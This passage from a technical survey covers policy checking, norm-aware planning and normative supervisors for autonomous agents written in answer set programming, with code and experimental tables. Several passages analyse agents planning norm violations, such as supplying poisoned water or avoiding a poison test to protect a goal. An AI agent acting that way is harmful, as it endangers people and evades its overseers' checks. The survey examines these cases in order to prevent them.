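| Category | What the answer sets contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly compliant | `permitted(e)` in all of them |
| Non-compliant | `-permitted(e)` in all of them |
| Underspecified | neither atom in any of them |

With the two rules above and no preference, entering the ward belongs to none of these categories, because the answer sets differ on it. For obligations, the agent either complies, by doing everything it must and nothing it must not, or fails to comply.

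Gelfond and Lobo used a different middle category, "weakly compliant", for actions that the policy does not entail are prohibited. Inclezan proved that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant, so the two labels cannot separate explicitly permitted actions from those nobody has considered. Her term "underspecified" covers only the unconsidered actions. An agent that relies on weak permission may take them.

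Actions performed together are harder to classify. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden ward while playing a permitted announcement. Inclezan's definition counts a combination as non-compliant only if every part of it is forbidden, so this one would not count. In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) count a combination as non-compliant if any part of it is, which seems the better choice for a safety rule.

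### Finding flaws in a policy

Inclezan's method is meant for the people who write policies. She starts from an example by Gelfond and Lobo, to which she adds the last rule:

1. A military officer may not command a mission they authorised.
2. A colonel may command a mission they authorised.
3. A military observer can never authorise a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

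If the first two rules are strict, they contradict each other for a colonel who has authorised a mission. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that both were defeasible and gave the second priority. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to a programmer who may know less about the subject than the policy's author. She would rather show the author the two sentences that conflict, so every rule in her version has a label and a copy of its original wording.

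In the direct translation, a colonel who has authorised a mission leaves the program without an answer set, and the solver gives no reason. In the reified translation, "not permitted" is only a term inside `holds`, so the solver can derive both conclusions and carry on. (Inclezan's claim that the answer sets of the two translations correspond one to one can therefore be true only of consistent policies.) A further rule then finds the culprits:

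```
inconsistency(E,R1,R2) :- holds(R1), head(R1,permitted(E)),
                          holds(R2), head(R2,neg(permitted(E))).
```

Other rules look up the wording of R1 and R2 and list the conditions that made them apply.

To test whether an action is underspecified, the policy author adds two constraints that discard every answer set in which the policy permits or forbids it. If an answer set remains, the action is underspecified. Either no rule mentions it, or every relevant rule has a condition that failed, in which case the program lists the failed conditions. Such a gap can be harmless, but an agent that prefers explicitly permitted actions may never choose one that the author forgot to permit.

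An action is ambiguous if the policy addresses it but doesn't settle its status. The program then looks for two defeasible rules that reach opposite conclusions, whose conditions hold, and that no preferred rule has switched off. For the robot with the medicine, it would return d1 and d2.

Clashes between permissions and obligations need their own check, because the translation treats only `permitted(e)` and `-permitted(e)`, or `obl(h)` and `-obl(h)`, as opposites. Inclezan ranks three kinds by urgency:

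1. The agent must do something that it may not do, like an officer whose superior orders them to command a mission they authorised.
2. The agent may do something that it must not do.
3. The agent must do something about which the permissions are silent.

Tummala and Inclezan's traffic rules seem to contain a clash of the second kind. A defeasible rule permits driving on green, and a strict rule obliges the car not to move when a school bus has stopped. At a green light near a stopped bus, both conclusions hold. The clash matters little, because the car violates a norm only if it drives. Meyer and Inclezan had dealt with such cases by letting obligations override contrary permissions and rejecting any policy in which a clash remained. Inclezan later preferred to report clashes and let the policy's author decide.

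A conflict between two duties is easy to miss. If d1 obliged the robot to stay out and d2 obliged it to enter, neither would defeat the other, because `obl(-enter)` does not count as the opposite of `obl(enter)`. The program would have a single answer set containing both duties, so the policy would be consistent and categorical even though the robot could not obey it. Inclezan defines this case separately, as a conflicting policy.

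All these checks compare rules about the same action. A duty to stop at location 5 and a duty to drive on from there involve different actions, so the checks don't flag them, even though no car can do both. The policy's author has to look for such pairs by hand, as Hatschka did with his driving rules, or combine the policy with the description of what the agent can do.

There are other restrictions. The conditions of a rule may not mention permissions or obligations, which excludes a norm such as "if you enter without permission, report it" unless the author copies out the conditions of the ban. The definitions also test one action in one state at a time, and twenty true-or-false fluents already allow about a million states. The solver could search for a problematic state itself if a choice rule generated the states, but Inclezan does not report any running times or trials with policy authors.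 (Three of her printed rules also need a repair before a solver will accept them, since each has a variable in its head that no condition binds.)

Some of these tasks predate Inclezan's method. In *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, Craven, Lobo and colleagues combined authorisation and obligation policies with a model of how a system behaves. She takes the terms "modality conflict", for an action that is both required and forbidden, and "coverage gap" from later work by the same group.

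### Explaining a decision afterwards

After an agent acts, a reviewer can identify the norm it broke from the atom `violated(r6(5),1)` and the stored wording of r6. But the list of violations can be incomplete. Suppose quiet hours and an infection both forbid entry, the permission to deliver medicine outranks the quiet-hours ban, and the infection ban outranks the permission. A robot that enters with medicine is then listed as violating only the infection ban. Because the permission's condition is true, it still disables the quiet-hours ban, even though the infection ban overrides the permission.

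A reviewer may also want to know why a norm applied. The goal-directed system s(CASP) can print a justification tree, which has the answer to a query at the top and the rules and facts that support it below. For the car that fails to stop, the tree would look roughly like this in English:

```
The car violates r6 at location 5 in step 1, because
    r6 applies there in step 1, because
        there is no evidence that its condition is false;
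    r6 requires the car to stop; and
    there is no evidence that the car stops.
```

The third line shows how missing information is treated. The duty arose because nothing had ruled out pedestrians, whether or not a sensor had detected any.

Users of clingo can use xclingo, which Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz presented in 2020. The programmer attaches short texts to rules or atoms in comment lines, and xclingo assembles them into a tree for each conclusion of interest. It does not trace conditions under default negation, so with the translation above its tree would not mention the pedestrians. To include them, the programmer would have to rewrite the line that tests a rule's conditions.

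People who ask why an agent did something often want to know why it did not do something else. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, answer such questions for a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty norms, eighteen of them preferences of individual nurses. If a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the framework adds a constraint forbidding that day off and runs the solver again. The new schedule violates norm `pdo4`, under which Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday, so the framework prints the stored text of that norm.

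The method is less reliable when the solver cannot finish. The search stalled on a question about why a nurse called Howard did not get a certain day shift, so the program used the latest schedule it had found, in which a colleague lost her preferred shift. The explanation still states that all possible schedules would violate some norm, which an unfinished search does not establish. The note that other schedules might violate different norms does not correct this claim.

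Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine understood each explanation on first reading, but three wanted more information about Zelda's case and five about Howard's. The researchers asked whether the explanations were clear and detailed enough, but did not test whether reading them helped anyone notice a bad decision.

### The comparison with soft constraints

Tummala and Inclezan argue that it would be difficult to identify the violated rules, and how they led to the total penalty, if the norms were soft constraints. They do not test this. It is true of a bare weak constraint and of Hatschka's common core. But a programmer can record each violation with an extra rule, as in the fence example, and attach the penalty to that record:

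```
violated(quiet,W) :- enter(W), forbidden(W).
:~ violated(quiet,W). [5@2, quiet, W]
```

The answer set now includes the norm and the ward, and the penalty is the same as before. Tummala and Inclezan's own program also uses weak constraints over atoms that contain the label of the violated rule. The difference comes from the labels, which can be used with or without AOPL.

The other arguments for AOPL are stronger. Preferences between rules determine which norms apply before anyone adds up penalties, so an agent that follows a valid exception has no violation to explain. The checks for ambiguity and gaps also require norms to be represented as data. With weights alone, conflicts that the policy's author never considered go undetected. A programmer could add preferences and checks to soft constraints too, but the result would be much like the reified translation.

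### What the checks take for granted

Checking a policy cannot establish that its predicates match the world. Meyer and Inclezan assume that the agent observes correctly and accurately records the results of its own attempts to act. If a camera misses a pedestrian and the program records that nobody is crossing, r6 does not apply, and the car drives on without a violation in its log. A justification tree for that decision would still be logically correct. Even with perfect sensors, the wording of a predicate can cause the same problem, for instance if `pedestrians_are_crossing` leaves out a child about to step off the kerb. Finding such errors requires comparing the program's facts with what happened on the road.

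The checks also cannot determine whether the norms are the right ones. A policy that permits every action unconditionally and contains no other rules is consistent and categorical, and leaves no action underspecified. In the military example, once both rules are defeasible, the author can remove the ambiguity by preferring either the colonel's permission or the ban. The program accepts either preference, so somebody with authority over the officers has to decide whether colonels should command missions they authorised themselves.

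## Planning under norms

AOPL's checks concern one action in one state. An agent can also get into trouble through a series of individually harmless actions, for example by driving into a corridor whose only other exit leads through a forbidden ward. To avoid this, it has to consider the norms while planning.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In answer set planning, which Lifschitz presented under that name in 1999, the programmer describes the actions and the goal, and each answer set contains one plan.

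### A planning program

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a parcel from the pharmacy to the operating theatre. It can go through ward a, which takes two moves, or along two corridors, which takes three:

```
#const n = 3.
step(0..n-1).
link(pharmacy,a).  link(a,theatre).
link(pharmacy,c1). link(c1,c2). link(c2,theatre).
at(pharmacy,0).
1 {move(X,Y,T) : link(X,Y); wait(T)} 1 :- step(T).
:- move(X,Y,T), not at(X,T).
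:- wait(T), not at(theatre,T).
at(Y,T+1) :- move(X,Y,T).
left(X,T) :- move(X,Y,T).
at(X,T+1) :- at(X,T), step(T), not left(X,T).
:- not at(theatre,n).
```

The constant `n` is the horizon, so the robot has three steps. At each step, the choice rule picks exactly one action, either a move or a wait. The two constraints below it rule out moving from a room the robot is not in and waiting before it has arrived. Waiting at the end lets a short plan fill the horizon. The rule for `at(Y,T+1)` gives the effect of a move, and the last line discards every answer set in which the robot does not reach the goal.

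The rule that contains `not left(X,T)` expresses inertia, meaning that the robot stays where it is unless it leaves. Without this rule, the program could not derive the robot's location after the robot waits. In a larger program, one inertia rule can cover all fluents, so the programmer need not list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

The program has two answer sets, one for each route. Now suppose that the robot must not enter ward a during quiet hours. As a hard constraint, the norm is `:- move(X,a,T).` As a cost, it becomes a weak constraint, here with another one below it that prefers short plans:

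```
:~ move(X,a,T). [5@2, quiet, T]
:~ move(X,Y,T). [1@1, length, T]
```

| Norm | Plan with horizon 3 | Plan with horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | either route | through the ward |
| Hard constraint | corridors | no plan |
| Cost, ranked above plan length | corridors | through the ward, penalty 5 |
| Cost, ranked below plan length | through the ward | through the ward |

If the norm is a hard constraint, the robot never breaks it, but delivers nothing when the horizon is short. If breaking the norm instead carries a penalty at the higher of two priority levels, the robot breaks it only when it can't otherwise arrive in time. If the programmer swaps the levels, the robot goes through the ward to save a single move.

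The horizon therefore works like a deadline, and one that is too short can make a violation look necessary. Programmers often do not know how many steps a plan needs, so they start with a short horizon and lengthen it until a plan appears. This is safe when the norm is a hard constraint. If a violation only adds a penalty, the search would stop at horizon 2 and return the route through the ward, although one more step would have avoided the violation.

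In *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Inclezan, Harders and Tummala use a planning module of this kind with a default horizon of 10. They assume the agent knows the whole initial state and every action has a single, predictable outcome. Without these assumptions, a plan that appears to comply with the norms might not do so when the agent carries it out.

### Safe, Normal and Risky agents

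Once a program can compare plans, a designer has to decide what makes one plan better than another. Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, defined three behaviour modes for agents with AOPL policies:

| Mode | Non-compliant actions | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | excluded | highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions | shortest plan |
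| Normal | excluded | shortest plan | highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions |
| Risky | allowed | shortest plan | none |

A Risky agent neither seeks nor avoids violations. Safe and Normal agents differ only in how they treat underspecified actions, which the policy neither permits nor forbids. In an example from Inclezan and colleagues, an agent can reach a room in four moves that are all explicitly permitted, or in two moves that break no rule but are not all explicitly permitted. A Safe agent takes the longer route, and a Normal agent takes the shorter one.

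An agent that prefers plans with a higher percentage of explicitly permitted actions may add pointless ones. If two of a plan's four actions are explicitly permitted, adding six more permitted actions raises the share from 50 to 80 per cent. Inclezan and colleagues observed such behaviour in a test with rooms and locked doors. An agent in Cautious mode, their later version of Safe, took ten actions where one in the counterpart of Normal took four, because it went out of its way to unlock a door, which was explicitly permitted.

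They also introduced two new modes. A Paranoid agent accepts only explicitly permitted actions. It found no plan in any of their eleven traffic scenarios, since traffic rules mostly list what is forbidden. A Lazy agent obeys all obligations but may take actions without permission. It minimises the percentage of such actions, so it prefers a plan with two in twenty to a plan with one in five.

The Lazy mode also makes the wording of a norm matter. In Tummala and Inclezan's traffic rules, a car is "not permitted" to roll over a stop sign but is "obligated not to" enter a closed street. A Lazy driver could therefore run the stop sign but never enter the street, although this difference may be unintended.

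### Changing the mode during a plan

A rescue robot might start in Safe mode and need to switch to a riskier mode when time runs short. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes a program that lets a human controller make this change. The program keeps a record of everything up to the switch and makes a new plan from that point. It evaluates each past action under the mode in force at the time, just as new laws usually do not apply to past conduct.

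The main example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations, each with low, medium or high risk. The robot should collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, in Normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones, and in Risky mode it ignores both the risks and the order. In one scenario, the complete plan has 14 actions in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky. A robot that switches from Safe to Normal at step 3 and to Risky at step 7 finishes in 10 actions.

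The robot does not plan for the possibility that the controller will change its mode. To keep the robot useful in a mode that rules out the full goal, Glaze and Inclezan treat each ore as a subgoal and make completing as many subgoals as possible the top priority. In one scenario, the silver is in a medium-risk location next to the gold. In Safe mode, the robot collects the gold and then waits indefinitely unless the controller changes the mode.

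Switching back to a safer mode is more complicated. The rules forbid the Safe robot from moving into medium- or high-risk locations, but not from staying in one. If the controller switches from Risky to Safe while the robot is in a high-risk location with no low-risk neighbour, the robot has to stay there. A rule that lets it take the least risky way out would prevent this.

Each mode switch requires another run of the solver. In 14 scenarios with rooms and doors, a plan in a single mode took about 7 to 10 seconds, and a plan with one switch took about 13 to 16 seconds. Six people who tried the program's graphical interface found it easy to change modes, but Glaze and Inclezan did not test whether simulations helped anyone improve a policy, which is the main use they propose.

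### Penalties for each norm

Risky mode ignores norm violations, so it doesn't distinguish driving 5 mph over the limit from driving at pedestrians. Tummala and Inclezan therefore extend AOPL with a penalty for each norm, on a scale from 1 to 3. For example, `penalty(r6(L),3)` sets a penalty of 3 for violating the duty to stop for pedestrians. The car incurs the penalty at every step in which it violates the norm, and an action that breaks two norms incurs both penalties.

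In their traffic example, a car has to get from location 6 to location 1. A Risky agent regards three plans as equally good because each has four actions. Adding up the penalties separates them, on the assumption that the car keeps to the speed limit wherever the example does not mention its speed:

| Plan | Violations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Through 5, 4 and 3, without stopping for the pedestrians at 5 | pedestrians (3); also a red light before 1, if it is red (3) | 3 or 6 |
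| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last stretch at 65 mph | "Do not enter" sign at 8 (3); 20 mph over the limit of 45 (3) | 6 |
| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last stretch at 45 mph | "Do not enter" sign at 8 (3) | 3 |

If the light is not red, driving past the pedestrians incurs 3 penalty points, the same as entering the closed street at a legal speed. Entering the closed street and speeding incurs 6, so the solver ranks it as worse than driving past the pedestrians. The scale has no penalty above 3 for endangering people, so the solver treats it like any other serious offence.

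The solver breaks such ties by travel time. Tummala and Inclezan assign 15 time units to a stretch at up to 35 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph, 5 units above that, and 2 units to a stop. In non-emergency mode, the car minimises penalties first and time second. In emergency mode, it reverses the order.

To protect pedestrians and school buses, they raise the penalties of those two norms to 50 points and add a hard constraint:

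```
:- add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).
```

The constraint discards every plan that incurs a penalty marked as high. The 50 points alone would not have been enough. Seventeen 3-point violations add up to 51, and in emergency mode any saving of time outweighs any number of points. With the constraint in place, the plan past the pedestrians disappears. A non-emergency car then prefers entering the closed street at a legal speed to doing so while speeding. An emergency car prefers the 65 mph plan, because it saves 5 time units on the last stretch. (Neither car has to enter the closed street if the horizon leaves time to stop for the pedestrians and the rest of that route is clear.)

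When every plan harms somebody, as in the trolley problem, the hard constraint would leave the car with no plan. Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing it in such cases with a weak constraint at level 3, above both time and ordinary penalties.

### What the experiments with penalties measured

Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with Harders and Inclezan's on two small domains, using clingo on an ordinary laptop and averaging ten runs per scenario. In the Rooms domain, an agent crosses a building of nine rooms, some of them locked, burning or contaminated. In the Traffic domain, a car drives between fourteen locations under eleven policy statements. The table gives the range of average run times in seconds over both modes of each program:

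| Domain | Penalties | Penalties, revised | Harders and Inclezan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.2–0.4 | not reported | 2.3–3.4 |
| Traffic, 10 scenarios with six speeds | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Traffic, 3 scenarios with eleven speeds | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 | 0.6–1.2 |

In the Rooms domain, the penalty program was roughly ten times as fast and found plans of the same length. Tummala and Inclezan think it was faster because it does not compute percentages of compliant actions. On the road, it was slower because it also had to choose a good speed for every stretch, which took up to 16 rounds of optimisation compared with at most 6. The revised version ignores norms about actions that the car cannot physically perform.

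The argument for the slower program is that it finds better plans. In six of the thirteen traffic scenarios, the emergency plan was longer than the Risky one because the car stopped for pedestrians or a school bus. The older program also sometimes chose 5 mph on a street with a limit of 25, because speed did not affect plan length. Tummala and Inclezan describe the differences in plan quality and print one comparison in full, but their tables contain only run times and plan lengths.

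In that comparison, an emergency car has to get from location 6 to location 4 while pedestrians are crossing at location 5. Under the older program, the car drives past them. Under the new one, it obeys the duty to stop at location 5 before continuing, but it approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a street with a limit of 25. In this model, stopping takes 2 time units at any speed. Travel takes the same time at every speed above 55 mph, and exceeding the limit by 20 mph or more always carries the same 3-point penalty, so the solver ranks 65 mph and 85 mph equally. The constraint guarantees that the car obeys the rule as written, but not that the pedestrians are safe.

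### When goals and norms compete

A penalty is easier to judge next to the value of what the agent gains by incurring it. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, give each goal a value and each norm a cost. An agent may have several goals that it cannot all achieve, and a plan needs to achieve only one of them. The utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of the norms it violates:

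```
utility = values of achieved goals - costs of violated norms
```

The ASP program generates plans and returns those with the highest utility. Actions take time and can overlap, but the agent cannot start two at the same moment.

In their disaster example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. A running hospital is worth 25 and a survivors' camp 18. The hospital needs medics, medicine and a water supply, while the camp needs a secured area and a shelter. Two norms apply:

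- After detecting a shock, the agent must not start to build a shelter for 3 time units. A violation costs 5.
- After detecting poison in the water, it must stop the supply within 2 time units. A violation costs 10.

Shams and colleagues show three plans. One achieves only the hospital goal and has a utility of 25. Another achieves both goals but twice breaks the ban on building, because each new detection of a shock restarts the ban. Its utility is 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. The best plan achieves both goals without a violation and has a utility of 43. Detecting the shock, evacuating, securing the area and building the shelter take 1, 5, 3 and 4 time units, which add up to the full horizon of 13, and the ban expires long before the building starts.

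In this example, the method avoids an unnecessary violation, but a small change makes the optimal plan violate the norm. Suppose the agent detects poison first and has enough time to finish the camp as well. Fetching medicine takes 3 time units, so if the agent stops the water on time, the hospital never has water and medicine together. Complying then leaves only the camp, with a utility of 18, while leaving the water on gives 25 + 18 − 10 = 33. The optimal plan therefore supplies the hospital with poisoned water, because the goal requires water but not clean water. The errors are in the goal description and the penalty for violating the norm, and the solver cannot detect them.

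Norms in this model take effect only through the agent's own actions. Detecting poison is one of those actions, so the agent has no duty to stop the water unless it first tests it for poison. If testing threatens a valuable goal, the planner has a reason to avoid the test. A designer can prevent this by treating the poison alarm as an event outside the agent's control, or by making the test obligatory.

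Shams and colleagues prove that their program finds exactly the plans that their definitions allow, and call the implementation a proof of concept. But the printed program differs from the formal model in places. In the model, nobody can build a shelter once the agent has detected a shock. The evacuation needed for the camp requires that detection, so the camp is impossible. The program leaves this condition out. It also adds up goal values without labels to tell them apart, so two achieved goals worth 20 each would count as 20 in total.

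### Whether an agent should be able to plan a violation

Researchers call an agent regimented if its norms are constraints it cannot break. Shams and colleagues object that such an agent sometimes has to give up an important goal or norm to obey a minor norm. Tummala and Inclezan give rescue operations as an example. *BDI reasoning with normative considerations* makes the related objection that some designs for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions interfere with the agent's reasoning and restrict it more than the norms require.

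Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, discuss agents that choose their own goals and revise their plans as they go. Such an agent may commit a foreseeable violation even if it carries out only part of a plan. For agents that must meet ethical or legal standards, they therefore move the reasoning about goals and norms to a stage before the agent acts.

Separating simulation from action resolves part of the disagreement. Inclezan's group also wants to model people, who speed and run red lights, so that policymakers can see how a rule works in practice. A simulated driver must therefore be able to speed, but that is no reason to let a real car do so.

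Letting a real agent plan to violate norms is most justified when the norms conflict in a way nobody foresaw. If the norms are hard constraints, the program then finds no plan, and doing nothing can also be a violation. But many of the usual examples do not involve an unforeseen conflict. A written exception is enough to let an ambulance exceed the speed limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty for speeding would also permit speeding in cases that no legislator would have excused.

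Tummala and Inclezan's repair is a reasonable compromise. It treats norms that protect people from harm as hard constraints and assigns penalties for violating the rest. It works only if the hard constraints are few enough to be compatible and somebody has checked which violations the penalties permit. An agent that plans a violation should also report it before acting, when there is time, so that a person can reject the plan. None of the planners described here makes such reports by itself, but the atoms that record violations already contain the necessary information.

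### Deadlines and lasting duties

Many norms concern periods instead of single moments. A robot may have to clean itself within three steps of leaving ward a, or keep a door shut all night. *Governing Governance* describes several logics for such norms. In one of them, O(α < ρ < δ) denotes an obligation that begins with α and requires the action ρ before δ. The obligation persists from one state to the next until the agent fulfils it.

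In a planning program, the time steps are already there, so a few rules are enough:

```
pending(clean,T+1,T+3) :- left(a,T).
pending(N,T+1,D) :- pending(N,T,D), not do(N,T), T < D.
violated(N,D)    :- pending(N,D,D), not do(N,D).
```

The atom `pending(N,T,D)` means that duty N is still open at step T and due by step D. If the robot leaves the ward at step 4, the duty to clean is open from step 5 and due by step 7. Cleaning at step 5, 6 or 7 fulfils it. Otherwise the program records a violation at step 7.

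The rule writer still has to decide whether a duty continues after its deadline. In these rules, as in Shams and colleagues' program, the duty ends once the agent has violated it. That suits an obligation to send an invitation before a party. But a borrower must still return an overdue book, so that duty should continue alongside the fine.

A plan can also end before the deadline. The rules above count a duty that is still open as violated, even if the robot could fulfil it after the plan. Rules restricted to steps within the horizon would not count it as violated, so a robot could escape the duty by leaving the ward at the last moment. Shams and colleagues avoid the choice by assuming that all deadlines fall within the plan.

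Duties to maintain a condition, which were awkward in Hatschka's encoding, become simpler in a planning program. A single rule covers the duty to keep a child dry:

```
violated(dry,T) :- wet(child,T).
```

The rules for effects and inertia determine which actions lead to a wet child, including indirect ones such as going outside before it rains. But the norm applies only up to the planning horizon, so a plan whose last action takes the child outside complies even if the rain starts one step later.

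Writing time steps by hand becomes tedious when norms refer to the order of events, for example "no visitor may enter after an alarm until a nurse has checked the room". Temporal logics have operators for this, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In 2013, Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré combined a temporal logic with obligations to form a temporal deontic action logic for verifying compliance with norms in ASP.

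*Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (Cabalar, Kaminski and colleagues, 2018) adds operators about the past and the future to ASP. It restricts traces, which are sequences of states, to finite length because plans normally end, and this also lets existing solvers do the computation. The resulting system, telingo, extends clingo and uses its incremental solving to avoid starting again each time the horizon grows. According to *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020), telingo unfolds the temporal operators into ordinary ASP rules. As of that paper, its grounder did not use the temporal information.

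On a finite trace, "eventually" means "before the plan ends", so a duty to clean the robot eventually has an implicit deadline, which moves later if the planning horizon is extended. On an infinite trace, the same duty has no deadline, so no finite delay violates it. If a norm is meant to protect somebody, writing the deadline into it is safer than relying on either reading.

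## Checking and correcting a learned policy

A planner works out its actions from a description of the world. Many agents instead learn what to do by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward or a penalty after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and makes the best choices afterwards. After each action, the agent corrects the estimate:

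```
Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + α * (r + γ * max Q(s',b) - Q(s,a))
```

Here r is the reward just received, s' is the new state, and the maximum runs over all actions b available in s'. The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. After training, the estimates rank the actions in every state, and the learned policy takes the highest-ranked one.

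The policy's ranking of actions reflects only the rewards used in training. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to obey all the traffic rules but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. The usual way to add a norm about cyclists after training is to retrain the car, which is expensive and may take too long for a car already in service. An ASP program can instead check the ranked actions against the new norm before the agent acts, leaving the learned policy unchanged. If the best-ranked action breaks the norm, the agent can take the next one down.

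### Filtering one action at a time

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a filter of this kind, the normative supervisor. The original version uses defeasible deontic logic instead of ASP. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes what it does at each step:

1. It translates the current state into facts, for example that a ghost is one cell to the north.
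2. It adds the norms as rules, along with constraints saying that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. It passes everything to SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic, which finds out in linear time which prohibitions follow.
4. It removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the best-ranked action that remains.

If every action is forbidden, a "lesser evil" module scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates and allows only those with the lowest score. The supervisor needs a description of the current state but no model of how the environment will change.

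Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with the ASP system DLV and wrote the norms as weak constraints over their common core. At each step, the program receives the positions of the agent and the objects around it, and its optimal answer sets show which moves are forbidden. A hard constraint keeps it from forbidding every move. When every move breaks some norm, the solver drops the prohibition with the lowest penalty, so no separate module is needed to choose the lesser evil.

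Both groups tested their supervisors on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him. After he eats one of the larger pellets, the ghosts are scared for a while, and he can eat them for extra points. Pac-Man wins by eating all the pellets and loses if a ghost that is not scared catches him. A learned policy that can tell when ghosts are scared has good reason to hunt them, so a ban on eating ghosts goes against what it has learned. Hatschka and colleagues used three sets of norms:

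- Vegan: Pac-Man must not eat any ghost.
- Vegetarian: he must not eat the blue ghost but may eat the orange one.
- Weak vegan: he must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating a ghost.

At each move, the program enforces the bans on eating ghosts by forbidding Pac-Man to move towards a scared ghost that is one or two cells away, or to stand still if such a ghost could run into him. The weak vegan norms also require a record of earlier events, but the program starts afresh at every step. Once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, the supervisor adds that fact to every later program.

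The agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games from the same starting position:

| Norms | Supervisor | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | SPINdle | 0.023 / 0.020 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | ASP | 0.013 / 0.018 | 91.2% | 1,217 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | SPINdle | 0.010 / 0.790 | 94.0% | 1,414 | 9.8 s |
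| Vegetarian | ASP | 0.001 / 0.788 | 90.6% | 1,366 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | ASP | 0.002 / 0.043 | 89.9% | 1,204 | 6.7 s |

Under the vegan norms, the differences in wins and ghosts eaten could be due to chance. Under the vegetarian norms, the ASP version ate one forbidden ghost in 1,000 games instead of ten, but it won fewer games and scored less. The 3.4-percentage-point gap in games won is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their Pac-Man prioritizes avoiding forbidden ghosts over winning. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the norm matters compared with the task.

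The ASP supervisor took about a third less time than the SPINdle one, but the SPINdle figures come from the earlier study, so the two may not have run under identical conditions. The weak vegan norms are the only set with an exception and a duty that follows from eating a ghost. They took no longer than the other sets, but there is no SPINdle result to compare them with.

Neither version prevents every violation. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a large pellet from perpendicular directions, Pac-Man eats the pellet, which scares the ghost, and then eats the ghost. The supervisor misses this violation because the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move. Pac-Man can also get stuck between two scared ghosts, with no choice but to eat one of them.

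### What filtering costs the agent

Neufeld measured how much filtering hurt an agent's performance in a smaller game, played on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost and a ban on eating it. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games. The experiment did not use ASP, but an ASP filter that removed the same actions would have had the same effect on the agent.

| Training | Filter | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
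|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | none | 0.851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Game score only | SPINdle | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
| Score and norm | none | 0.142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Score and norm | SPINdle | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448 |

The filter stopped the first agent from eating ghosts, but the agent won far fewer games. This is partly because Q(s,a) estimates the reward from taking a and then continuing with the best-ranked actions, some of which the filter will remove later. The ranking can therefore lead the agent along a route that the filter then blocks. Neufeld compares this to a car on a road that leads through private property it may not enter. If the car gets this information only at the boundary, it has to turn back, although it could have taken another road from the start.

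The second agent learned about the norm during training. Whenever SPINdle could prove an action forbidden, the agent received a penalty of 1 in a separate reward function. It chose actions by first minimising expected violations and then maximising expected score. (Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which learned policies have the fewest expected violations.) Training alone did not stop the agent from eating ghosts. Training and filtering together gave the best results, with only one ghost eaten in 1,000 games, again by accident at a large pellet.

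These penalties work poorly for contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the agent ought to do a, ought to do b if it does not do a, and could also do c. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do a implies that both b and c are forbidden. Both get the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer b. Neufeld suggests graded penalties as a possible remedy. Hatschka's contrary-to-duty template would already rank b above c, because doing b violates one duty, while doing c violates two.

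### A policy fix for the next k steps

Like AOPL's checks on single actions, a one-step filter can miss an action's later consequences. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that a legal action can make a later violation unavoidable, and that a small violation can sometimes prevent a worse one later.

Adam and Eiter therefore look further ahead. They consider norms that an agent has to comply with at every moment, such as "do not kill". When it turns out that the learned policy π violates such a norm Φ at time t, they look for a replacement policy π' that causes as little further violation as possible. Each violation has a penalty p, which can depend on the state and the time. The environment may develop in several ways, so they judge π' by its worst possible course:

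```
cost(π') = max over all courses of events under π'
           of the sum of p(Φ, state, time) after t
```

A policy fix is a policy with the lowest cost. If several policies tie for the lowest cost, Adam and Eiter prefer the one whose actions rank highest in the learned Q-values, hoping that the agent will still collect a good reward. If the cost is zero, they call the fix strict.

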